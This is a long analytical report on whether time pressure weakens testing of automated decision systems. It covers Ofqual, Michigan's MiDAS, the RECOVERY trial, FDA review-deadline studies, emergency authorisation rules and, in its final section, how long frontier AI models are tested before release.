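The exam algorithm needed stronger evidence than the hospital index did. A doctor who sees a low score can also see that the patient is struggling to breathe, and gets another score 15 minutes later. The algorithm set hundreds of thousands of grades at once, and most students had no independent check on theirs. Ofqual collected far more evidence than a hospital like Parkview, but its system still failed more publicly.

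More testing would have helped the hospitals. Some had started using the index on COVID-19 patients without checking it, and Parkview had run only a reduced test. With a few more weeks of data, both would have known which scores to act on. Running its 2019 test on another five years of results would not have helped Ofqual, because it had never decided what result would be too poor to use. Its five published aims for the algorithm include fairness, consistency and being easy to explain, but no minimum accuracy. It chose the best of 11 methods, which could still have been unacceptable. The case doesn't quite count as overriding a bad result, because Ofqual had no agreed limit to override.

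Ofqual also withheld the most useful evidence for too long. It announced on 22 May that schools' past results would often outweigh teachers' grades, but published the full accuracy tests only on results day, almost twelve weeks later. If schools had seen in May how many students were likely to get the wrong grade, they could have pressed for appeals based on students' own work while there was still time to organise them.

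## Was urgency the cause? Comparisons and natural experiments

Anyone who asks whether haste causes bad systems starts with a sample made up mostly of failures, because failures tend to attract more investigation. Ofqual's exam algorithm is one of the best-documented automated decision systems, largely because it failed in public. If students had accepted their grades, few people would have read its accuracy tests. A royal commission investigated Robodebt, but a system that a ministry launched in three weeks and that worked may have left only a press release.

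An invented example shows how misleading the record of known failures can be. Governments launch 1,000 systems, 200 of them urgently. Urgency makes no difference to the failure rate, and one in ten fails in both groups, which gives 20 urgent failures and 80 others. But urgent systems deal with problems that are already in the news, so journalists and auditors uncover half of the urgent failures and only an eighth of the others. The public record then contains ten of each, so urgent systems account for half of the known failures even though they are only a fifth of all systems. The record can also understate urgent failures, since an agency may shut down an emergency system after a few months, before anyone has checked it.

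### Why organisations drop systems

Redden and colleagues identified 61 systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned, by asking experts and searching news reports and official websites. The most common reason for stopping was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, categorised as "effectiveness" (31 cases), followed by criticism or protest from civil society groups (26), critical reporting (24) and legal action (19). Many systems were stopped for several reasons. These categories describe why governments stopped, so they don't show whether urgency played a part. A system launched in a hurry and one launched carelessly without time pressure would both be listed under "effectiveness".

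*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted gone, comparing the 24 that their owners abandoned with those that survived. The comparison helps explain what makes a campaign against a system succeed, but the sample includes no systems that succeeded without attracting critics. The researchers also favoured cases with enough public documents to build a timeline, and they suspect that some owners had unpublished reasons for abandoning their systems, such as financial forecasts. The reasons for launching a system early are probably even harder to find.

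A more useful approach is to look for cases where urgency and weak testing come apart.

| | Weak testing before launch | Strong testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | SAVE's expansion to voter rolls; Epic's risk score at some hospitals in 2020 | The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 drugs; Togo's cash payments by phone |
| **Not urgent** | Michigan's unemployment fraud system | Most new drugs, after five to ten years of human trials |

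If urgency always lowered the evaluation bar and nothing else did, the top right and bottom left cells would be empty.

### Michigan had 26 months

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with MiDAS. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman 2026) describes how the new system handled people whose records didn't match. The software posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched back six years, so many of these people had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency didn't write or phone to tell them. If a claimant didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software recorded fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. In less than two years the state accused more than 40,000 people of fraud.

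Some of the accusations came from averaging quarterly earnings over the weeks, the same mistake as in the later Robodebt scheme, which averaged annual pay. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that also point to a data-import fault that often left the software without the information it needed.

The 93 percent in that headline comes from a first batch of cases. Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned 20,965. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a lower final rate, with the state reversing 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone and that nobody had appealed. If the first batch all belonged to that group, the rate for the rest of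 the group was about 74 percent. Investigators had also worked on another 22,589 cases, and the state reversed 44 percent of those.

The state said that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. Three months earlier, however, when the state was partway through reviewing the cases that staff had handled, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72 percent of the reversals up to that point to averaged wages.

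Michigan did not build MiDAS in response to an emergency. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the project took 26 months and cost about $44 million, and the agency boasted that it was on time and under budget. One of the project's aims was to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. Gilman adds that the cuts included nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. The new system also dropped the old requirement that a person review each accusation.

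Published accounts focus on what happened after the launch, so the claim that earlier testing was weak is partly an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because an error rate near 85 percent would have shown up in almost any comparison with an investigator's findings. Once the system was live, the agency also had little incentive to look for errors, because its income from fraud cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. It kept issuing automated findings until August 2015, when it was under pressure from the federal government and the courts.

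Michigan is not an isolated case. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI ethics tend to assume that deployed systems work, when many can't do what their makers claim. They sort the failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after launch and exaggerated claims by vendors. A deadline might contribute to engineering mistakes, but it has much less to do with a vendor selling software for an impossible task, such as reading a person's character from their face. Their examples are known failures, so they can't show what share of all systems fail, but they do show that systems can fail for many reasons other than a rush.

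### A drug trial in nine days

The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments shows that a crisis need not lower the standard of proof. It tested drugs, not software, but its organisers faced the same epidemic as the hospitals that were adopting risk scores. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan.

The researchers saved time by simplifying enrolment and data collection, but they kept a randomized comparison. Doctors at 176 British hospitals entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned each patient to a drug or to usual care. Staff filled in one short follow-up form, and the researchers got much of the remaining data from existing health records. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which requires no special equipment to measure.

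By June they had an answer on dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who didn't. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3 percent of those given the drug died, against 41.4 percent of the others. Among patients who needed no oxygen, the drug didn't help and may have done harm (17.8 percent died, against 14.0 percent). A trial of 20 patients at one hospital would have been too small to show which patients should get the drug.

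The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors in many countries were already prescribing for COVID-19, did not reduce deaths. The doctors who prescribed it outside trials were under no more pressure than those who enrolled patients. The difference was that Britain had a national health service with linked records, and senior medical officials who urged hospitals to join the trial. This suggests that how well an organisation tests during a crisis depends heavily on how it prepared beforehand.

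### Togo pays first and refines later

Togo's government had no register of poor households when the pandemic closed businesses in spring 2020. In April it began paying informal workers around the capital by mobile phone, choosing them by the occupation listed in the voter register. The rule was crude, but it got money to people quickly, which gave the government time to develop a better method for poor rural areas.

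It worked with academics and the charity GiveDirectly, using a machine-learning model to estimate each person's wealth from their phone records. People who make few calls and receive few from abroad, for example, may tend to be poorer. The team surveyed phone users in September to train the model on real measures of poverty, and payments based on the model began in November.

*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) focuses on exclusion errors, meaning poor people wrongly left out. The phone model made 4 to 21 percent fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government was considering, such as paying everyone in certain districts. It made 9 to 35 percent more than methods that rely on a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. The study found no systematic pattern of errors falling more heavily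 on women or particular ethnic groups.

By most standards the model was still inaccurate, and it missed about half of the poorest people in the rural programme. Others had already missed out because they had no SIM card or hadn't heard of the scheme. But the team had compared the model with the available alternatives, and a mistake meant that someone missed a payment, not that the state pursued them for a debt. Togo's system belongs among the well-tested ones because of what its government and partners measured, even though the results were sobering.

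### Social Security's slow software

The US Social Security Administration had one of the worst backlogs of any benefits agency. Between 2008 and 2019, most people who appealed a refusal of disability benefits waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 died before getting a final decision. Yet the agency did not rush Insight, software that warns staff about some 30 kinds of possible mistake in draft or finished decisions, such as citing an age rule that doesn't apply to the claimant.

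*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency introduced Insight in stages. In early 2017 the agency let some of its appeals staff use the tool voluntarily. It then found that the tool did not slow them down, and most of the users it surveyed found the warnings accurate and easy to understand. The agency extended Insight to all appeals staff late that year and to hearings staff about a year later.

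The appeals office had found time for this by first raising output. It set productivity targets and cut the training period from 18 months to five, and cases completed per employee rose from 94 in 2009 to 161 in 2017. It then moved about 6 percent of its staff to long-range data analysis projects. Managers did this quietly, without asking for money, so that nobody would expect quick results.

The office also tried a model that predicted which pending cases would succeed. The model was poor because it marked 10 percent of cases as likely wins, when only about 3 percent usually succeeded in full. But the office used it only to move those cases up the queue, and hid the predictions from the people deciding the cases. Wrong predictions may have made some claimants wait a little longer, but no claimant lost benefits because a judge had seen one.

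The Insight case is weaker evidence than RECOVERY. Glaze and one of his co-authors, Gerald Ray, worked at the agency, and they acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been limited. A tool that suggests where to look for mistakes also needs less proof than one that accuses people of fraud. Although the backlog was severe, nobody had promised Insight by a particular date. The case fits the idea that a backlog harms testing less than a fixed launch date, but one agency's experience isn't enough to establish that.

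### What deadlines do to drug approvals

The best quantitative evidence comes from drug regulation, where agencies make thousands of similar, dated decisions and collect reports of what happens to patients afterwards. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees for reviewing new drugs and, in return, expected it to meet deadlines. The deadlines later became six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. The agency had faced no such limits in the previous two decades.

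Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines. In the original article, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Their odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5).

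Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the intervals are wide, and moving a handful of withdrawn drugs from one group to the other could change the result. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged the analysis in the same journal that year, and the researchers later corrected it. The original odds ratios therefore suggest the direction of the effect but are not a reliable measure of its size.

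*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later study with a longer sample, again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's expert committees suggested that the damage happens late in a review, when officials settle a drug's warnings and the plan for managing its risks. Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might accept this damage. Everyone can see a missed deadline at once, and the agency may lose money and staff over it, while a bad approval can go unnoticed for years.

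A good rival explanation is that reviewers can finish easy cases early but keep asking questions about drugs that worry them until time runs out. The drugs approved in the last weeks would then include the riskiest ones even if nobody had rushed. Comparing them with drugs that had spent just as long in review before 1992 helps only partly, because the new fees also paid for more reviewers.

Other studies do not settle the question. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received black-box warnings. This is evidence against deadlines having made drugs less safe overall, although extra staff could have offset the harm. Patient Care Online's *Drug Safety Post FDA Approval* summarises a study by Downing and colleagues (2017) of 222 drugs approved between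 2001 and 2010, in which drugs approved near the deadline had more safety problems. The study also found fewer problems among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. Those drugs may have been easier to review, but the result is a reason not to assume that a fast review is a rushed one.

### The December surge

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this difficulty by studying deadlines that no law imposes. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8 percent would fall in December. The actual share was 15 percent in the United States and 21 percent across the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also jumped before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Official targets can't easily explain this pattern, since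 the FDA's reporting year, for example, ends in September. It looks more like regulators finishing work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reported side effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The evidence is firmer for Europe (95 percent interval roughly 6 to 32 percent) than for the United States (about zero to 50 percent). In years when regulators left more approvals until December, the number of reports per December drug was also higher, as one would expect if workload mattered.

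The three economists tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target. Controlling for market size didn't remove the effect, so the drugs' popularity is unlikely to explain it. There is also little sign that companies timed risky applications for a lax December review, because drugs with an official deadline in December, whatever month the FDA actually approved them, had no more side effects than the rest.

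Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They start with 77 drugs approved in December each year and about 1,200 side-effect reports per drug. An increase of a fifth adds about 18,500 reports, of which 7.6 percent are deaths. The estimate is too precise for the data, because a report that lists a drug as the main suspect doesn't prove that it killed the patient, and doctors leave many side effects unreported. The calculation also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The economists accept that laxer reviews might do good on balance if regulators are normally too cautious, but they see no reason why the right amount of caution should fall just before Christmas. One of their proposed remedies is to hold December approvals for a second look in January.

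These reviewers were assessing drugs, not software, and companies had already spent years collecting the evidence, so a deadline could weaken only the final review. A welfare agency in a hurry can cut the trial itself, and it usually evaluates its own system. Urgency could therefore weaken evaluation more for automated decision systems than for drugs, but nobody has measured this.

### Pressure that builds up over years

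Most of these studies look for the effect of a particular date. Research on industrial accidents suggests that pressure can also act gradually. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that an organisation works within three limits: it goes broke if it spends too much, its staff can't cope if it asks too much of them, and it has an accident if it takes too many shortcuts. People notice the first two limits every day, but they may not notice the third until they cross it. So they keep finding cheaper and easier ways to work, and drift towards an accident without anyone deciding to be unsafe.

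Social Security's appeals office found something similar when it studied its judges' errors. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly all the errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that skipped part of the required procedure. The shortcuts usually still produced an acceptable decision, so the judges had no reason to stop using them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such habits become official in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and their managers revised how much damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before Challenger's last launch, some engineers objected that the weather was too cold for the seals, but by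 then the organisation had been recording damaged seals as a tolerable risk for years.

Vaughan's account makes it harder to tell whether urgency was the cause. She argued that the pressure to fly had shaped what everyone regarded as normal long before that night, and she rejected the popular story that managers knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. An agency could likewise launch a poorly tested system in a calm month because busy years had taught it to expect little testing. This may be what happened with the asylum summarisation tool. But if pressure from any time in the past counts, almost every failure can be blamed on urgency, and the claim becomes impossible to disprove. To support such an explanation, one would need records showing that the agency once required more evidence and gradually stopped.

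### How strong the causal case is

A deadline can probably make a final check worse. The drug studies suggest this in several countries, for both official and unofficial deadlines, and there is a plausible reason for it. The size of the effect is uncertain even for drugs. Among automated decision systems, the link is clearest for SAVE, where a judge found that officials were scrambling to obey an order.

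Urgency is much less likely to be the main reason public bodies launch bad systems. The desire to save money could also be the main reason, and it is easy to confuse with urgency because a budget often creates both. Robodebt had a savings target and a deadline, while Michigan had a savings target and plenty of time, and its system still failed badly. PATTERN and the exam algorithm had tight deadlines but no savings to deliver, and both went through large accuracy tests before launch, though those tests missed important problems. Four cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that an agency is more dangerous when it profits from its system's errors than when it is only short of time.

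To settle whether urgency lowers the evaluation bar, researchers would need to list systems as they launch, before anyone knows which will fail. They could record each system's deadline, expected savings and tests, then compare urgent and ordinary launches within the same agency. The list would also need to include systems that nobody ever complained about.

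## When less testing is justified, and what emergency rules allow

An agency that skips a test to launch sooner may be doing the right thing. For people like the Americans who died waiting for a decision on their disability benefits, another eight weeks of testing does real harm. In such cases, the argument for a lower evaluation bar is that the agency should launch now because waiting harms people, the new system is probably better than the present process, and staff can find any faults during use and reverse the damage.

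### Testing the argument for launching now

Delay harms people only if the system would have helped them. London and Kimmelman (2020) make a similar point about medicine in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, they rejected the idea that a crisis calls for exceptions to high scientific standards. They want health authorities to present trials as a way to deal with uncertainty without compromising patients' interests. If nobody knows whether a drug works, a patient who gets the usual care instead has not clearly lost anything. The same is true of a claimant whose case a caseworker handles in the old way during a trial of an automated system.

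This reply applies better to accuracy than to speed. Without a trial, an agency can often tell that software will pay people five weeks sooner, but it can't tell how many people the software will wrongly refuse.

It is harder to defend the premise that the system is probably better, because that is what a test would establish. London and Kimmelman want regulators to avoid emergency authorisation for treatments whose merits are still unproven. The RECOVERY trial, for instance, did not bear out doctors' hopes for hydroxychloroquine. A crisis also makes earlier evidence less useful, since the new patients or claimants may be unlike the people whose records the developers used. Still, the system should be compared with the present process rather than with perfection. If overworked staff get a quarter of cases wrong, software that gets a fifth wrong is an improvement. But an agency that has measured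 neither its own error rate nor the software's cannot tell whether the software would be an improvement.

When faults are found in use, some people suffer from them first. Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, accept that AI tools can save lives in a pandemic and that governments may need them quickly. But according to a summary by CSER, a Cambridge research centre, *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), urgency does not justify neglecting oversight and risk assessment. Developers and governments should do that work as urgently as they deploy the tools. Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, reports that for Jess Whittlestone this means anticipating problems, finding better ways to build in safety and reliability, and having technical expertise at every stage.

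Relying on live use to reveal faults also has practical problems. Staff who are too busy to test a system before launch are often too busy to monitor it afterwards. Some faults also produce no complaints. A claimant who is wrongly refused may appeal, but if software fails to flag a patient who then collapses, her doctor may blame the disease. The "ethics with urgency" proposal is right about the value of preparation, but it offers little help to an unprepared manager who has a queue today and needs to know how much checking is enough.

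Even if all the premises are true, they justify launching now for only some people. An agency could launch the system in half of its offices, chosen by lot, so that claimants there could benefit at once while the agency found out whether it worked. In McGill University's *COVID 19 treatments and vaccines*, London and Kimmelman say that rigorous research can be the "most efficient way" to learn which treatments cause which results. They also want regulators to bring enough hospitals into the same study for it to finish quickly. That would have helped hospitals with too few patients to test the Epic score alone.

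London and Kimmelman's position is too strict for some software, though. They were writing about treatments that can injure or kill. A tool that only changes the order in which staff open files can do little damage in a week, and an administrator can switch it off in minutes. Demanding full proof before using such a tool could harm the people in the queue more than it protected them.

### A rule for deciding whether to test first

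A test is worth the delay if

**q × d × L > T × B**

- *q* is the chance that the system has a serious fault.
- *d* is the chance that the test finds the fault if there is one.
- *L* is the harm the fault would do before anyone found it in live use.
- *T* is how long the test delays the launch.
- *B* is the benefit lost for each week, or other unit of time, that the launch is late.

The rule assumes that the agency would fix any fault the test found. It also requires the agency to measure *L* and *B* in the same unit and to count effects on everyone, not just on its own budget.

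*d* depends on the kind of test as well as its size. PATTERN's accuracy test was very large but was unlikely to find the coding mistakes in its data. An agency in a hurry should therefore start with the checks that have the highest chance of finding a serious fault per day of testing.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agency has software that can decide 5,000 housing benefit claims a week. There is a one-in-five chance that a fault makes the software wrongly refuse a tenth of all claims, or 500 a week. Each wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm. Without a test, the agency would take 12 weeks to notice the pattern in complaints and appeals, so *L* is 12 × 500 × £1,000, or £6 million. A four-week test on old claims would have a 90 percent chance of finding the fault. Each week of delay costs claimants £150,000, mainly because they wait longer for their money.

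The test saves 0.2 × 0.9 × £6 million, or £1.08 million on average, and the delay costs 4 × £150,000, or £600,000, so the agency should test first. It doesn't need to know *q* exactly, because the test is worthwhile as long as the chance of a serious fault is above about 11 percent. That helps, since nobody really knows *q* for a new system, and the people who estimate it are often the ones who want to launch.

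A staged launch is better still. The agency could give the software a tenth of the claims for one week while staff recheck all 500 decisions. If the fault exists, about 50 people get wrong refusals, and staff are very unlikely to miss it. *L* drops from £6 million to £50,000, and the other claimants wait one week instead of four. The average costs, excluding staff time, are as follows.

| | Cost of delay | Average harm from the fault | Total |
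|---|---|---|---|
| Launch for everyone at once | £0 | £1,200,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Four-week test, then full launch | £600,000 | £120,000 | £720,000 |
| One week on a tenth of claims, then full launch | £135,000 | £10,000 | £145,000 |

If staff also check each refusal before sending it, the software need not harm those 50 people. But a staged launch works only if the agency waits for the results before expanding, which HMRC failed to do with its child benefit checks. One week is also too short to reveal some faults, such as wrong approvals that lead to demands for repayment a year later.

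Irreversible harm can change whether the agency should test first. Suppose delay costs £300,000 a week instead. The four-week test then costs £1.2 million and saves £1.08 million on average, so if the only choice is between that test and a full launch, the agency should launch. Now suppose that one in 50 of the people it wrongly refuses is evicted before it corrects the mistake, and that it counts each eviction as £100,000 of harm. Over 12 weeks, 6,000 wrong refusals would lead to 120 evictions. *L* triples to £18 million, and the test saves £3.24 million on average. That is more than the test costs, so the agency should test first.

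In this example, fixing the software would not give those families their homes back. Waiting can also do permanent damage, as it did to the disability claimants who died in the queue, and the agency has to count that in *B*. The risk of irreversible harm therefore favours whichever option exposes fewer people to it, which is not necessarily more testing. Often the better option will be a small launch in which staff check every decision before it takes effect.

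### What 300 perfect results leave uncertain

A short test can miss a fault because the fault is rare. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, after a test with no errors. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

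For 300 test cases, 3/*n* is 1 percent. If the system then makes 50,000 live decisions, about 500 of them could be wrong even though the test found no errors. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 500. To reduce that limit to 50, the agency would need 3,000 test cases without an error.

The limit is much higher for small groups. If 15 of the 300 test cases come from one ethnic minority, the error rate for that group could be about 18 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut, which is less exact for small samples, gives 20 percent.) If the group also makes up 5 percent of the live cases, as many as 450 of its 2,500 decisions could be wrong.

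The same arithmetic gives a value for *d*. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a test of 300 cases has only a 26 percent chance of including one. The fault would affect about 50 people in 50,000. A short test followed by careful monitoring may be enough if each of them gets a payment a week late, but it is not enough if each of them loses an asylum claim and faces removal to a country where they are in danger.

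These figures also rest on the assumptions that the test cases are independent, that they resemble the live ones, and that the checker recognises every error. The agency may learn much less from 300 claims from one office in one week than from 300 across the country, because the single office's claims involve the same staff and the same kinds of claimant.

### Three legal exceptions

Emergency rules must specify in advance some of what the decision rule leaves to judgement. The three below apply to medical products in the US, AI in US federal agencies, and high-risk AI systems in the EU.

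| | US emergency use authorisation | US waiver under M-25-21 | Article 46 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The FDA, once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it | The chief AI officer of the agency that wants to use the system | A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale |
| On what standard? | The product may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative | Meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | There are exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life and health |
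| For how long? | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes the authorisation | No end date, but the officer must recertify it every year | A limited period, while the ordinary assessment continues |
| Must fuller proof follow? | Not automatically, though the product needs ordinary approval or clearance to stay on sale afterwards | No | Yes, "without undue delay" |

### Emergency authorisation for patient-risk software

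On 26 May 2020, early in the pandemic, the FDA (2020) used its emergency power to authorise CLEWICU, software from the Israeli company CLEW Medical meant to help doctors decide which intensive care patients to watch most closely. One of its models predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube within eight hours, and the other predicts whether they will need drugs to support their circulation. The agency had to find only that it was reasonable to believe the software "may be effective", not that it worked.

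The evidence for CLEW's models was fairly thin. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), CLEW built them from patients at two Massachusetts hospitals between 2006 and 2017, then tested them on patients at two hospitals in another health system. This was proper external validation, but neither group included anyone with COVID-19. The breathing model identified 54 percent of the patients who later needed a breathing tube, and only 4.7 percent of its warnings were correct. For the circulation model, 18.5 percent of warnings were correct.

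Those were corrected figures. When the FDA authorised the software, MedTech Dive reported that 5.5 percent of the patients flagged for respiratory failure later needed a breathing tube. A week after the authorisation, the company told the agency about corrections to its validation testing, and on 30 June the FDA (2020) approved new performance tables. The change was small, but the FDA had authorised the software using figures whose errors its review had not caught.

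The authorisation may still have been reasonable. The software supplemented normal monitoring, so a false alarm usually meant that a nurse checked a stable patient. But overcrowded intensive care units were short of nurses, and 20 false alarms for each correct one could take up a lot of their time. The FDA expected the software to reduce false alarms, but showing whether it did would have required a trial in a working unit.

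The agency did not require that trial. It waived the usual manufacturing quality rules and told CLEW to report patient harm, keep records and state in its advertising that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved the product. Harm reports are a poor way to find missed warnings, because someone has to realise that the software should have given one.

By September 2020 another company, Dascena, had better evidence for a similar tool, COViage. The FDA (2020) authorised COViage after Dascena had tested it on COVID-19 patients admitted to three hospitals between 1 March and 3 June. Since Dascena could collect data on COVID-19 patients within months, the FDA could have authorised CLEWICU in May on the condition that its maker did the same by the autumn.

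The FDA could also have limited where and for how long hospitals used the software. Israel's health ministry had approved CLEWICU for three medical centres, until the end of the crisis or the end of 2020. The American authorisation had no such limit on sites. It also covered intensive care patients who did not have COVID-19, because the FDA thought it impractical to make doctors separate them from those who did.

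The better of the two models, CLEWICU, did later get a fuller review. In February 2021, the FDA gave it ordinary clearance for predicting unstable circulation (Brusco, 2021). But in March 2026 the FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* still listed the emergency authorisations for both CLEWICU and COViage, although the federal public health emergency had ended in 2023. The authorisations could outlast it because they depend on a separate declaration, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices During COVID-19 Pandemic*.

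That declaration will end for medical devices on 26 December 2026, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), and makers who still rely on it must then use the standard routes. The end date is six years and seven months after the FDA's letter for CLEWICU. When an exception lasts until an official decides that the emergency is over, it can easily continue after the reason for it has gone.

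### Waivers that American agencies hardly use

Under M-25-21, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum requirements for a high-impact system on either of two grounds. The first is that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall. This is close to the decision rule above, because it compares the harm of testing with the harm of not testing. The second is that meeting the requirement would unacceptably impede critical operations, which does not account for the people harmed by the system's errors.

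Under OMB's memo, the officer cannot delegate the decision and must reassess a waiver if the agency's use of the system changes significantly. But the officer can renew a waiver every year without collecting any of the missing evidence. The memo also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the official who wants the system in use also decides whether it can skip the test. The main outside check is the duty to disclose waivers, which the Trump administration added to the earlier process, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

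Agencies had hardly used waivers by the April 2026 deadline for meeting the requirements. FedScoop describes only one, in which the Department of Energy waived an independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Some agencies did the compliance work or withdrew the systems. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for its 90 high-impact systems in live use and moved four others back to development or retired them. Other agencies reclassified systems. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft office assistants at another laboratory were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions look defensible, since office software is unlikely to be the main basis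 for decisions about people's rights. NASA said that its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by their faces. The department may have tested the app thoroughly, but the public can't tell. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024, which gave them about two years' notice.

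The small number of waivers therefore does not show that agencies met the requirements. A waiver creates a written record that an agency must defend every year, which is more work than changing a label or publishing nothing. Strict rules for waivers are of limited use if agencies can avoid the ordinary requirements without requesting one.

### Europe's exception to rules that have not started

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include software that helps officials assess benefit claims or asylum applications. Under RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national authority can let a particular system start before the assessment is complete. Accepted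 reasons include protecting the environment or key industrial and infrastructural assets. They do not include saving money or clearing a backlog, though a backlog that endangered people's health might qualify.

Article 46 also requires the authority to conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements before granting permission. On paper, the exception postpones the formal assessment without lowering the standard. It is hard to see how an authority could be confident of that conclusion before the assessment is finished, so a lot will depend on what evidence it asks for. In an urgent situation, police and civil protection authorities can use the system first and request permission during or soon after use. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

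The exception in Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical use yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The postponement took effect six days before the duties would have started.

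The new dates could themselves create a rush to deploy. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already in use on the starting date unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that launches benefits software in November 2027 would therefore have more than two and a half years to meet requirements that would apply immediately to the same software launched a month later. It could put off the assessment without an emergency and without using Article 46.

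## How long frontier AI models are tested before release

Competitive pressure rarely ends, and it is especially strong at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This is because each extra week of testing gives a rival another week to release first. If this pressure lowers the evaluation bar, the time labs allow for testing is an obvious place to look for the effect.

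People use "testing time" for three periods: the lab's own testing, which often starts early in training; the time external evaluators have access to the model, usually near the end; and the gap between the last tested version and the release. Labs save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an evaluator may get one that differs from the model the public uses.

The length of GPT-4o's testing before release depends on which tests are counted. Outside red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, worked on successive checkpoints from early March 2024, about two and a half months before OpenAI released the model on 13 May. But The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had compressed its own tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before those tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut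 corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

### What the public record shows

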